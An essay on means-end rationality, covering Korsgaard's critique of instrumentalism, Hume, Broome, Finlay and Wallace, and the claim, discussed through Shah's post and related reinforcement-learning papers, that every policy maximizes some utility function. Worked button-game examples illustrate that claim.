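# Can an Agent Fail by Its Own Standards? Korsgaard on Instrumental Reason and the Claim That Every Policy Maximizes Some Utility Function

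## What do means-end reasoning and utility maximization ask of an agent?

Philosophers who study practical reason, our capacity to work out what to do, often start from small failures like this one. A student says she wants to pass an exam on Friday. She knows she cannot pass without studying, and nothing stops her from studying, but she spends the week on other things. One can say she failed by her own standard, since she had a goal, knew what it took to reach it and did not do it. One can also say she did not fail at anything because, despite what she said, she wanted a free week more than she wanted to pass, and she got one.

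Both accounts fit everything an observer saw her do, and it matters a good deal whether anything else could decide between them. Philosophers ask whether a person can be irrational relative to her own aims, without anyone having to judge those aims. Decision theorists, who study choice mathematically, ask whether an agent can fail to maximize its own utility. Researchers who try to predict how advanced AI systems will behave face the same problem, because they base some of their predictions on the assumption that a capable system will have consistent preferences.

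### Ends, means and the requirement that links them

An end is what an agent is trying to achieve, and a means is a step the agent takes toward it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as means steps that cause the end (flicking a switch to turn on a light), steps that are part of it (playing one measure of a sonata), and steps that make it possible (registering for a conference in order to attend). For the student, passing is the end and studying is the means.

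Wanting something is not enough to make it an end. A person can coherently want a BMW, to use the encyclopedia's example, but be unwilling to work the kind of job that would pay for one. Immanuel Kant wrote of willing an end, which is closer to intending it than to desiring it. So we first need to know whether the student intended to pass or only wanted to.

The means-end requirement is that an agent take the necessary means to her ends or give up those ends. She violates it when, at the same time, she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. She must believe that the means is necessary, because a traveler who intends to go to Alaska but does not intend to fly there may be planning to go by sea. She must also believe that she needs to intend the means now, because a new doctoral student who does not yet intend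 to file her final paperwork may trust herself to form that intention when the time comes. Similarly, a student who puts off studying on Monday because she expects to start on Wednesday has not yet violated the requirement. The philosopher Joseph Raz concluded that chances to violate it may be very rare.

An agent who violates the means-end requirement can comply by intending the means, dropping the end, or abandoning the belief that the means is necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*. Some philosophers prefer a narrower rule, by which whoever has the end must take the means. Under that rule, a poisoner who intends to kill his victim but cannot bring himself to buy the poison would be rationally required to buy it. The either-or rule avoids this unwelcome result, but it is also easy to satisfy. If the student gave up on the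 exam on Tuesday, she complied from then on, and it is hard for an observer to tell when, or whether, she gave up.

### Hume and the instrumentalists

Instrumentalism is the view that practical reason requires only that we take the means to our ends and never says which ends to have. It stems from David Hume's argument, in the section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) called *Of the influencing motives of the will*, that reason cannot oppose a passion. Reason discovers truth and falsehood. Only something that represents the world can be true or false, and a passion, in Hume's view, represents nothing. When I am angry, he argued, I no more refer to some other object than when I am thirsty or more than five feet tall. So reason cannot condemn a preference, even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratch on one's finger. Hume allowed that people may call a passion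 unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses inadequate means because she has misjudged causes and effects. In both cases, he thought, the fault lies in the judgment.

If the first account of the student is right, she misjudged nothing, so Hume's own position offers no obvious grounds for calling her irrational. The philosopher John Broome gave a starker example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is the only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Many interpreters have concluded that Hume was a skeptic about all practical reason, not an instrumentalist. Modern instrumentalists adopt his claim about ends and add a requirement that he may never have accepted.

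In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome also distinguishes two interpretations of Hume's claim. Extreme and moderate Humeans both believe that no preference is irrational on its own, but moderates hold that some combinations of preferences are irrational. One such combination concerns means. If you prefer the result of action A to the result of action B, and have no preference between the two actions in themselves, then it is irrational to prefer B to A. Moderates also rule out inconsistent sets of preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

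The student's case depends on the proviso about the actions in themselves. If she is indifferent between an evening with her notes and an evening elsewhere, and prefers passing to failing, the moderate Humean can call her irrational. If she dislikes studying in itself, the rule does not apply, and one has to compare the strength of that dislike with how much she cares about passing.

### Putting numbers on preferences

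Decision theorists make such comparisons with numbers. They start from an agent's preference ordering, a ranking of the options open to it, which they usually require to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Both conditions can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, for example, questions whether everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. But when both conditions hold over a finite set of options, the options form a single ranking, possibly with ties, and one can assign each a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. Such an assignment is a utility function.

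Numbers that record only the order of outcomes are of little use once chance is involved. Suppose that studying guarantees a pass and that, contrary to what the student in the opening case believed, not studying leaves a one-in-ten chance of passing. Ana and Ben both rank the three possible outcomes in the same order, from worst to best: a free week and a fail, a week of study and a pass, and a free week and a pass. To find out how far apart these outcomes are for each of them, we can use a question that the mathematician Frank Ramsey devised in 1926. We set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then ask what chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, the person would consider exactly as good as getting the middle outcome for certain.

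Ana answers three in four, so studying and passing has a utility of 0.75 for her. Ben, who hates studying, answers one in twenty, so its utility for him is 0.05. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Skipping study has an expected utility of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Free week, fail | 0 | 0 |
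| Study, pass | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Free week, pass | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility of studying | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Expected utility of not studying | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Expected utility maximization means choosing the option with the highest such sum, so Ana should study and Ben should not. The scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Multiplying all of Ana's numbers by 4 and adding 1 turns 0, 0.75 and 1 into 1, 4 and 5, and studying still has the higher expected utility, now 4 to 1.4. If neither of them studies, only Ana has gone against her own preferences.

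In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason to weigh risks by this sum. They considered preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with fixed probabilities, and added two axioms to completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if you rank B between A and C, some mixture of a chance of A and a chance of C is as good to you as B. Independence requires that if you like B at least as much as A, you also like a gamble between B and some third thing at least as much as the same gamble with A in B's place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. A theorem of this kind, which goes from axioms about preference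 to a description in terms of expected utility, is called a representation theorem.

Real people break the axioms, as the French economist Maurice Allais argued in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his example, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. With the utility of getting nothing set at zero, the first preference implies that 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 exceeds 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second implies the reverse. No assignment of utilities to these sums can satisfy both. So the theorem does rule out some patterns of preference, at least while everyone agrees that the outcomes are simply amounts of money.

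### Utility as a guide and utility as a summary

The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's preferences and is neutral about what preferences are. Most philosophers and decision theorists interpret a preference as a judgment that one option is better or more desirable than another, and they take such judgments to explain what the agent chooses. Utility then represents these judgments, which the agent's choices may or may not follow. Economists have often favored revealed preference theory, on which preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. On this view, completeness holds automatically, since an agent who must choose will choose something.

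Hubin (2001) pointed out in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* that "revealed preference" covers a modest claim and a strong one. The modest claim is that choices are evidence, perhaps the best evidence, of what someone prefers. Anyone who holds it can still say that Ana's idle week went against her preferences. The strong claim is that preference is choice, or a disposition to choose. An observer who applied the strong claim to Ana's week alone would have to conclude that she values studying and passing at no more than 0.1, whatever she said when asked about lotteries, and that she therefore chose well.

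The difference resembles that between a household budget and a bank statement. A family can overspend its budget but not its bank statement, which the bank compiles from whatever the family spends. A utility function is like the budget if the agent consults it or if it measures the judgments behind her choices. If an observer derives the function from her choices, it is like the statement, and maximizing it is no achievement. The economist Amartya Sen observed that when utility is defined this way, a person can hardly avoid maximizing her own utility unless her choices are inconsistent with one another. Hubin rejects even this exception because he thinks behavior alone never establishes an inconsistency.

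Consistent preferences surely don't always lead an agent to pursue what she really wants, even though the representation theorems seem to show that having such preferences is the same as preferring the means to her ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that there are many ways to be consistent. Someone whose choices all favor free weeks is consistent, but she may still have wanted the degree.

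### Standards that an agent could fail to meet

Many philosophers think that nothing counts as a requirement on an agent unless it is violable, meaning that the agent could fail to meet it. Kant's imperatives, for example, are commands to a will that can follow them or not. In *The Error Condition*, Jeremy Fix explains the idea by comparing laws of nature with traffic laws. If a piece of fruit fell faster than the law of gravity predicts, physicists would have to correct their formulation of the law, whereas a driver who keeps to the left in the United States is at fault and the traffic law stands.

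Hubin makes the point with the king in Antoine de Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who cannot bear disobedience. The king orders the prince not to yawn, learns that the prince cannot help it, and orders him to yawn instead. Asked to command a sunset, he consults an almanac and schedules the order for the evening. Because he adjusts his orders to fit what will happen anyway, nobody ever disobeys him, but he has no authority.

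The condition is harder to state exactly than it looks. Hubin imagines a participant in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments who refuses to give a stranger an electric shock because he thinks it wrong to harm the innocent. The shocks were fake, so he could not have harmed the stranger by pressing the button, yet the norm guided him. Hubin concludes that their source disqualifies the king's orders, because the king works out what his subjects will do and then commands it. Douglas Lavin, whose work Fix examines, distinguishes the demand that this particular agent be able to break the rule from the weaker demand that some kind of action would count as breaking it. The weaker demand allows for a perfectly rational being that is subject to the means-end requirement and never violates it. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay questions the means-end requirement itself, arguing that no interpretation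 of it passes both of his tests, possible violation and reasonable expectation.

An order to do whatever you are going to do fails even Lavin's weaker demand, because no action would break it. Such an order is vacuous, meaning that every possible agent satisfies it. A description can also be vacuous, which is a different defect from being inviolable. No apple has ever broken the law of gravity, but we can describe an apple that would, which is why we can use the law to predict how apples will fall. "She did what she most wanted" has no possible counterexample if what she most wanted is, by definition, whatever she did. In that case it fits the student who studies, the student who does not and the man on the windowsill, so nobody could use it to criticize any of them or to predict what they will do next.

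Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, argued in 1997 that instrumentalism leads to this position unless its defenders add something to it. Writers on AI have similarly argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function. Both claims are compatible with the student's first description. She may well have intended to pass, known what it took, and failed to do it. But anyone who says so needs a way to identify her ends other than by her conduct that week, and has to explain why she should be judged by those ends rather than the ones she acted on.

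## Why did Korsgaard hold that pure instrumentalism cannot tell an error from a change of end?

Most philosophers take for granted that practical reason requires us to take the means to our ends, though they disagree about whether it also requires prudence or morality. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) asked what makes taking the means a requirement. She thought instrumentalists could not answer, because they have no way to say that a person still has an end while she is failing to pursue it.

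Korsgaard argued that rationalists, who think reason simply recognizes that we ought to take the means to our ends, could not explain why recognizing this would motivate anyone. Empiricists in Hume's tradition start from desires, so they can easily explain motivation, but she argued that they could not explain how the instrumental principle guides anyone. This second argument is the one that bears on instrumentalism.

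### The argument in steps

Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, a lecture that she gave at the University of Kansas, restated much of the argument in a shorter form. Put together, the essay and the lecture yield these steps:

1. A practical reason must motivate a person, and it must also guide her by requiring something of her.
2. A principle can guide only those who are able to go against it.
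3. Instrumentalists do not let reason choose a person's ends, so some fact about her psychology has to settle what they are. Her end is whatever she has the strongest motive to pursue.
4. What she does then shows what her end was. If she seems to neglect an end, either she misjudged how to reach it or she wanted something else more.
5. Nobody, therefore, knowingly fails to take the means to her own end, and the instrumental principle merely describes how people behave.
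6. A principle that merely describes behavior cannot guide it, so instrumentalists have no requirement to take the means.
7. There can be such a requirement only if there are also principles about which ends to adopt.

Korsgaard's argument relies on the difference between making a mistake and being irrational. She imagines someone who adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing that it is vodka. This person does the wrong thing, but her action makes sense given what she believes, and once someone corrects the belief there is nothing left to criticize. Irrationality would have to be a fault in the will itself, found in a person who had all the facts right and still, by her own judgment, violated a principle of practical reason.

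In the lecture, Korsgaard was mainly attacking egoists who hold that reason directs each of us to satisfy our own desires as fully as possible, and who regard this as nothing more than instrumentalism. To combine the two views, they have to suppose that an addict does not "really want" heroin and takes it only because his addiction clouds his judgment. They keep his end fixed and change the belief they attribute to him, whereas an instrumentalist who infers ends from conduct changes the end instead. An interpreter who may change either one can interpret any action as a sensible means to some end.

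If the instrumental principle only describes how people act, Korsgaard argued, the word "ought" loses its usual meaning. "You ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would mean only that you would go if you understood what the visit would do for you. We use "ought" in a similar way when we say that a man who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he is not home, our prediction was wrong, but he has not failed at anything.

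### Howard and the needles

Korsgaard's example is a man named Howard, whose fear of needles keeps him from getting a treatment. Suppose he knows that he will die early without it. Most people would call him irrational. An instrumentalist might hope to agree, since Howard presumably wants to live and the treatment is a means to living.

An instrumentalist would struggle to find an error in what Howard does. He has not misjudged the facts. He is not taking the means to a long life, but he also has the end of avoiding needles, and refusing the treatment is an excellent means to that. If the two ends conflict, the means-end requirement allows him to give up the long life. An instrumentalist cannot object that a long life matters more than a few unpleasant minutes, because that objection relies on a principle of prudence, which tells Howard which of his ends to prefer. In the passage that Atheist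 Ethicist's *Korsgaard 03* (2018) quotes, Korsgaard concludes that without such a principle we have to say that fear settles which end Howard prefers, and that "there is no irrationality in the case."

The blog post takes Hume's side. It argues that Howard's fear gives him a reason to avoid the needle, but his other desires give him reasons to get rid of the fear, for instance through therapy. The post is right that a Humean can therefore criticize an end for getting in the way of other ends. But if Howard skips the therapy too, an observer again has to decide whether he is failing to pursue his other desires or cares about them less than about avoiding needles. The post also accepts that the instrumental principle is not a guide to action and treats it as a hypothesis for explaining and predicting people's choices. That position is consistent, but anyone who takes it can tell Howard that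 he ought to have the treatment only in the sense in which the man from the office ought to be home.

### From willing an end to required ends

Korsgaard's alternative starts from Kant's idea of willing an end. To will an end is to set yourself to bring it about, which already involves the thought of using some means. Howard might have willed to have the treatment in this sense, and his fear might then have kept him from going through with it. In *The Myth of Egoism* she described addiction and rage in much the same way, as making it hard for a person to guide himself by a reason he understands perfectly well. The addict then hides his failure from himself by deciding that just this once the drug will do him no harm. He really holds this false belief, but it comes after the failure and does not cause it.

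Korsgaard's alternative runs into a version of the problem she meant it to solve. If willing an end consists in setting yourself to take the means, then someone who takes no step toward the end has not willed it, and so has not violated anything. Korsgaard answered that people can determine their own actions partially and badly, much as they can speak a language badly. A speaker who breaks a rule of English is still recognizably trying to speak English, which is why the rule applies to her. If anything short of perfect English were not English at all, nobody could make a grammatical error. In the same way, she thought, willing an end and failing to will the means must count as a defective case of willing.

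This gives a sense in which Howard could fail, but it does not yet show that there are ends he ought to have. For that, Korsgaard needed the further claim, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone." Atheist Ethicist's *Korsgaard on Instrumental Rationality* (2018), a secondhand summary, presents her reasoning as a point about where an "ought" can come from. A person may find herself with a desire because she is afraid or depressed, for example. That is a fact about her, and Hume himself famously denied that one can derive an "ought" from an "is." The "ought" can pass from the end to the means only if she endorses the end as one she ought to pursue. On this reasoning, nobody can tell Howard that he ought to have the treatment without also holding that he ought to go on caring about his life.

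The same post objects that this makes action too intellectual. A thirsty deer that finds the stream too low will paw a hole in the ground and drink from that, without first endorsing its thirst. The example shows that desire and perception are enough for an animal to use means cleverly. Korsgaard could accept this, since she allows that animals act and holds that instinct does for them what principles do for us. But she was asking whether a creature could be at fault for not digging, and the example doesn't answer that.

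A better objection is that her conclusion goes further than her reasons. One can accept that a person must endorse an end before it binds her and still doubt that everybody must endorse any particular end. Korsgaard tried to connect the two claims through the idea of having a will. In a note to the lecture, she argues that someone whom any boredom or temptation could divert from her ends would be a "disunified heap of impulses," with no will distinct from them. She held that following the instrumental principle is part of what makes a person an agent, and she argued similarly for Kant's requirement to act on principles that could hold for everyone. But a determined criminal has a unified will too, so this argument seems to support steadiness in pursuing ends more readily than it supports any particular end. *The normative source of Kantian hypothetical imperatives* makes a related objection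 to her reading of Kant, arguing that she confuses the norms of instrumental reasoning with those of moral reasoning by tracing both to the agent's power to make laws for herself.

### How possible must error be?

Korsgaard took from Kant the idea that it must be possible to violate a principle, and she used it to criticize him. Kant wrote in a late work that we unavoidably seek our own happiness and therefore have no duty to seek it. Korsgaard replied that, by the same reasoning, there can be no imperative of prudence either.

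This version of the demand is strong because it excludes any principle that the people subject to it always follow. Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, objected that such a demand would leave no room for a perfectly rational agent. He preferred the weaker demand that each kind of practical thought have its own kind of defect.

Whether this weaker demand helps the instrumentalist depends on why nobody ever fails to take the means. One possibility is that failure is impossible by definition, because a person's end is whatever her conduct shows her to be pursuing. The principle then fails even the weaker demand, as would an order to do whatever you are going to do. The other possibility is that human psychology prevents failure, because anyone who sees that an action will achieve her end is always motivated to do it. The principle then satisfies the weaker demand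 even if no human being ever breaks it, because we can easily describe another kind of creature that sees this and stays unmoved.

Korsgaard had a separate argument against the psychological version. A habit of motivation is not a principle of reason just because it is reliable. Even if we could reliably predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticized, no one would conclude that reason requires it. So even if Lavin is right about the possibility of error, an instrumentalist who relies on psychology still has to say what distinguishes taking the means to one's ends from stamping one's feet.

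### Finlay's skeptical conclusion

Finlay's possible violation criterion in *Against All Reason?* is close to Lavin's weaker demand, since it requires only that it be logically possible to do something other than what the norm directs. Finlay's reasonable expectation criterion comes from the idea that the norm is a command of reason. Anyone who reasons must be able to see that the expectation is legitimate, and no intelligible challenge to it can succeed.

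He starts from the simple rule that if you desire an end and some action is a means to it, you ought to do that action. He then revises the rule until it looks much like the means-end requirement. The revised rule requires only that the agent try, because someone who trips over his shoelaces on the way is clumsy, not irrational. Under this rule, a person who desires an end and believes that some action open to her is necessary for it must either try to do that action or stop desiring the end.

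Finlay imagines someone who values world peace but believes that the only way to get it is to slaughter half the world's population. She should refuse the slaughter, but it would be absurd to require her to stop valuing peace as well, and she may not be able to. Having an end must therefore involve willing it, not only desiring it.

But it is difficult to say what willing is. If it were the act of deciding, the norm would stop applying as soon as the decision was made, often long before the time came to act. Finlay also considers volition, by which he means actually exerting oneself toward the end. But someone who decides tonight to drive to work tomorrow does not exert herself tonight, so deciding on an end does not guarantee willing it in this sense. It is also hard to see how anyone could break the norm on this reading, because a person who makes no attempt at a step she believes she must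 take now is hardly exerting herself toward the end. Finlay concludes that every interpretation, including those of Henry Sidgwick, Jean Hampton and Korsgaard, fails at least one of his criteria.

Korsgaard and Finlay agree that a coherent instrumental norm would need further norms of reason to support it. Korsgaard is sure that there is an instrumental norm, so she concludes that there are others. Finlay concludes that there is no instrumental norm, only desires and beliefs about how to satisfy them, because he is sure that there are no other norms to support it. His view is closer to Hume's than the views of most of Hume's followers are, since, as Reistma points out in *How a Modern-day Hume can Reject a Desire Categorically*, they treat means-end irrationality as a standard example of irrationality.

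Finlay therefore has to explain in some other way why the man singing on the windowsill of the burning hotel seems so plainly irrational. His argument also covers only people who take no sufficient means at all. He concedes in a note that choosing a worse means over a better one for no good reason may be irrational, though he thinks he could extend his case to cover this. He also recognizes that a decision must leave behind some lasting state that can produce effort when the time comes. If that state can persist in someone who does nothing when the time comes, she has broken the norm, and it seems reasonable to expect her either to act or to abandon the plan.

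### Holding an end fixed without requiring it

Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, bases his account on a state of this kind. He holds that choosing an end means committing yourself to a plan, which differs from both desiring the end and judging it to be good. A teacher might decide on the first warm day of term to skip his class and go to the beach, without believing that the pleasure of the beach gives him any reason to skip it. He has still chosen the beach, and he can be clever or stupid about getting there. Wallace observes that many of us are extraordinarily good at procrastinating, which is a kind of instrumental skill used for an end we do not endorse.

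Korsgaard cannot easily describe the teacher, because she thinks that choosing an action means accepting a general principle about one's reasons for it. If the teacher has accepted a principle that makes it all right to go, he is no longer acting against his own judgment. If he has not, then choosing does not always involve accepting such a principle. Wallace agrees with her that nothing counts as a choice unless we could fail to follow through on it. He thinks that the instrumental principle applies to whatever a person has committed herself to, good or bad, so she can violate it even if there are no ends that she is required to have. On this view, Howard is irrational if he committed himself to the treatment and stayed at home while still committed to it, but not if he only wished that he were healthy.

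In *What's Special About Humeanism*, Hubin (1999) defends the Humean side by separating two claims. The first, which he considers almost impossible to deny, is that whoever has a reason for an end has a reason for the means to it. The second is that a person's reasons come ultimately from what she desires, values or cares about. He warns Humeans against tying reasons too closely to motivation, because it seems undeniable to him that people sometimes lack any motivation to do what they have most reason to do. Howard may care a great deal about living and still feel nothing that would get him to the clinic. Hubin therefore rejects the idea that a person's strongest motive always shows what her end is. Korsgaard needs that idea to make failure impossible for a Humean.

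But Hubin also leaves people considerable freedom to say what their ends are. Suppose that I desperately want my estranged brother's respect, and a psychosurgeon offers to produce it by operating on his brain. Hubin argues that I can refuse without being irrational, because I wanted respect that I had earned. Howard might likewise say that he only ever wanted a long life without injections. Hubin would have to answer that the description of an end must match what the person actually cares about, so Howard cannot add the exception merely to excuse himself. This answer works only if there are facts about what Howard cares about that do not depend on what he ends up doing. Broome raises a similar difficulty for moderate Humeans.

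Sinhababu (2011), in *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality*, calls the position that Korsgaard attacks the "double-Humean view". On this view, people always do what they expect will best satisfy their desires, and doing so is always rational, so nobody could act irrationally. Sinhababu keeps both claims but measures desire differently in each. What a person does depends on the force her desires exert at that moment, while what it is rational for her to do depends on how strong those desires are as standing dispositions. A vivid sight or thought can give a desire more force than its standing strength would. If the sight of the needle does this to Howard's fear, he acts irrationally by the measure of his own desires, and this judgment doesn't depend on any claim about which desires he ought to have. Korsgaard could still ask why the standing strength of his desires, and not their strength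 in the clinic, should have authority over what he does.

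## In what sense does every policy maximize some utility function?

An instrumentalist who infers ends from conduct can find an end that fits whatever Howard does about the needles. Decision theorists can similarly prove that any way of behaving maximizes some utility function. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) uses this fact against a common argument about advanced AI.

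The argument begins with the claim that if an agent's choices violate expected utility theory, some other strategy would do better by the agent's own preferences. An agent much smarter than us would notice any such failure that we could notice, so we should expect it to look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Many people believe that expected utility maximizers are dangerous. Shah accepted that a very capable agent would look like a maximizer, but he argued that every other possible agent does too, so looking like one doesn't by itself show that an agent is dangerous.

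### Turning a policy into a utility function

A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action for every history it might face, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given time. Given an agent's whole policy, Shah defined a function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, so any departure from it lowers the agent's total.

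A small game shows how this works. An agent presses one of two buttons, Left or Right, three times, and nothing else happens. It might face seven histories: the empty one at the start, two after one press, and four after two presses. A policy has to name a button for each of them, so there are 2⁷ = 128 policies that leave nothing to chance. One is to press Left first and then always press the button that one did not press last. An agent with this policy presses Left, Right, Left. Shah's function scores the eight possible sequences of presses like this:

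| Sequence | First press | Second press | Third press | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, Right, Left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Left, Right, Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Left, Left, Right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Right, Left, Right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Left, Left, Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, Left, Left | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, Right, Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, Right, Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sequence the policy produces has the highest total. The same method would work for an agent that always presses Right, or one whose seven choices somebody fixed in advance by rolling dice. But we could fill in the table only by checking what the policy would do at each press. The function contains the same information as the policy, rewritten as ones and zeros, so it resembles the family's bank statement rather than its budget.

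Shah said that the construction was not new, citing *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The paper concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Leike and colleagues proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. To show that a suitable function could exist, they considered the set H of all histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends. If H is not empty, a function that rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H will make the intended behavior optimal.

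Leike and colleagues welcomed this because it means there is a reward function for any behavior a user might want. They added that in practice a model might be unable to represent such a function or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data. But Shah concluded from the same fact that we cannot predict what an agent will do just from knowing that it maximizes some function.

### Games that can end

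One of Leike's co-authors agreed with the post but pointed out in a comment that Shah's version needs a correction, because an agent might depart from the policy on purpose to collect utility for longer.

Suppose that pressing Right ends the button game at once. Consider the policy of pressing Right on the first turn and Left on any later turn. An agent that follows this policy gets a total of 1. An agent that presses Left on the first turn gets 0 for that turn, but the game continues. It then presses Left twice more, as the policy prescribes, and gets 1 each time, for a total of 2. In a ten-turn game it would get 9. So the policy does not maximize the utility function that Shah's method builds from it.

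The corrected version keeps utility at 0 on every turn after the first departure from the policy. Leike and colleagues had already built this into their rule. Every continuation of a history with a wrong move also contains that move, so an agent that leaves H can never get back in. Shah replied that he had been thinking of games that never end, for which both versions work. If each turn counts for nine-tenths as much as the one before, an agent that always follows the policy gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. An agent that departs from the policy on the first turn gets at most 9 under the original version and 0 under the corrected one.

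Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a related result with penalties. Their function assigns 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to every other action. No agent can get more than 0 in total, and one that follows the policy always gets 0, so prolonging the game never raises an agent's total.

| | Press Right at once, as the policy does | Press Left three times |
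|---|---|---|
| 1 for each press that the policy would make | 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| The same, but 0 after the first departure | 1 | 0 |
| −1 for each press that the policy would not make | 0 | −1 + 0 + 0 = −1 |

The penalties are Shah's numbers with 1 subtracted from each. If every game lasts equally long, this makes no difference, because every total falls by the same amount. If an agent can affect how long the game lasts, the choice of zero for a single turn matters, though the choice of zero for whole outcomes is still arbitrary.

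### What the construction proves, and for which policies

The construction proves that every policy maximizes some utility function. This sounds much like saying that the policy is the only one that maximizes that function, or that no other function fits the policy. The construction proves the first of these stronger claims in some cases and never proves the second.

Even without Shah's construction, we can show that every policy is optimal for some utility function by using a constant function, which gives every outcome the same number. If each press in the first button game is worth 1 whichever button the agent presses, each of the 128 policies gets a total of 3, so all of them are optimal. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if it gives all of them the same value. Saying only that an agent maximizes some utility function doesn't rule out this constant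 one.

Shah's function is more informative than a constant because it favors one way of playing. Skalse and colleagues build a function from a deterministic policy, one that never randomizes, and conclude that only that policy is optimal for it. But as their own appendix suggests, other policies can be optimal too, because changing what a policy does in a situation it never reaches does not change how well it does. In the button game, 16 of the 128 policies produce Left, Right, Left. They differ only in what they would do after presses that none of them makes, and they all get a total of 3.

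A stricter definition of optimality can separate these 16 policies. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), a paper on reinforcement learning, defines an optimal policy as one that does as well as possible after every history, including those it would never bring about itself. By this definition, Shah's original function makes exactly one of the 128 policies optimal. The corrected function does not, because after a wrong press everything is worth 0, so both buttons are equally good. The correction therefore works for games that end but doesn't distinguish policies that differ only after a mistake. The penalties work for games that end and also distinguish these policies.

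A policy that randomizes is optimal only if the options it randomizes between are worth the same. Suppose an agent tosses a coin before each press to choose between Left and Right. Its expected utility is the average of what it would get from each, which cannot be higher than the larger of the two. If Left is worth 1 and Right 0.4, tossing the coin is worth 0.7, so the agent would do better to press Left. If both buttons are worth the same, tossing the coin is optimal, but so is always pressing Left. The penalty function for this agent is constant, since the agent sometimes presses each button. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* cites a general result of this kind, that every environment of the sort it studies has an optimal policy that does not randomize.

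Giving utility to the act of randomizing would not get around this. An agent that strictly preferred a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome for certain would violate the independence axiom, so no expected utility function could represent its preferences. An observer can instead record how the coin lands. "Press Left on heads and Right on tails" is then a deterministic rule for histories that include the toss, and Shah's function ranks it above every other rule.

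Every policy, whether or not it randomizes, has more than one utility function that fits it. Some of the alternatives are harmless. Doubling every number in the table doesn't change how the sequences rank, and neither does adding 5 for starting with Left and subtracting 5 at the next press, whatever that press is.

Other alternatives matter more, because they fit the agent equally well in the original game but lead to different predictions when its options change. Suppose we change Shah's function for the alternating policy so that a correct first press is worth 10 instead of 1. The policy is still the best one after every history. Now suppose the agent can choose only between the sequences Right, Left, Right and Left, Left, Left. Under Shah's function these are worth 2 and 1, so the agent should choose the first. Under the new function they are worth 2 and 10, so it should choose the second.

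Even an observer who knew the whole policy would therefore not know which function the agent had, if it had one. This is a practical problem for researchers who try to infer rewards from behavior. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) is about learning reward machines, which track what has happened so far and set rewards accordingly. It assumes that the agent's policy over histories is known and still describes the problem as ill-posed, because several reward machines could make the same policy optimal. It defines a minimal machine as one that fits the policy with the fewest internal states, but such a machine need not be the one that produced the policy.

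### Why the axioms rule out so little

Shah argued that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content even if any behavior maximizes some utility function. The construction behind that claim makes the unusual assumption that we know the agent's whole policy and can foresee the history each action leads to. In such a world, the agent never has to choose between lotteries.

Two of the four axioms, continuity and independence, are about lotteries, so they rule out nothing here. The other two require the agent's preferences to form a complete and transitive ranking. An observer who sees the agent produce one of the available histories can rank that history first and the rest tied for second. In the button game, Left, Right, Left would be first and the other seven sequences would be tied. A ranking with only two levels cannot contain a cycle, so it is transitive whatever the agent did.

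In the discussion under the post, Shah described the theorem as a way to shorten the description of an agent's choices. To record which of the eight button sequences an agent would choose from each possible pair, we need 28 entries. If its choices are transitive, we can replace these with a ranked list of eight. The description shrinks even more when chance is involved, because we can make infinitely many lotteries out of the eight sequences, and the theorem shows that eight numbers are enough to determine every choice between them if the agent satisfies the axioms. Those numbers can be anything, so the agent may assign the highest one to any sequence.

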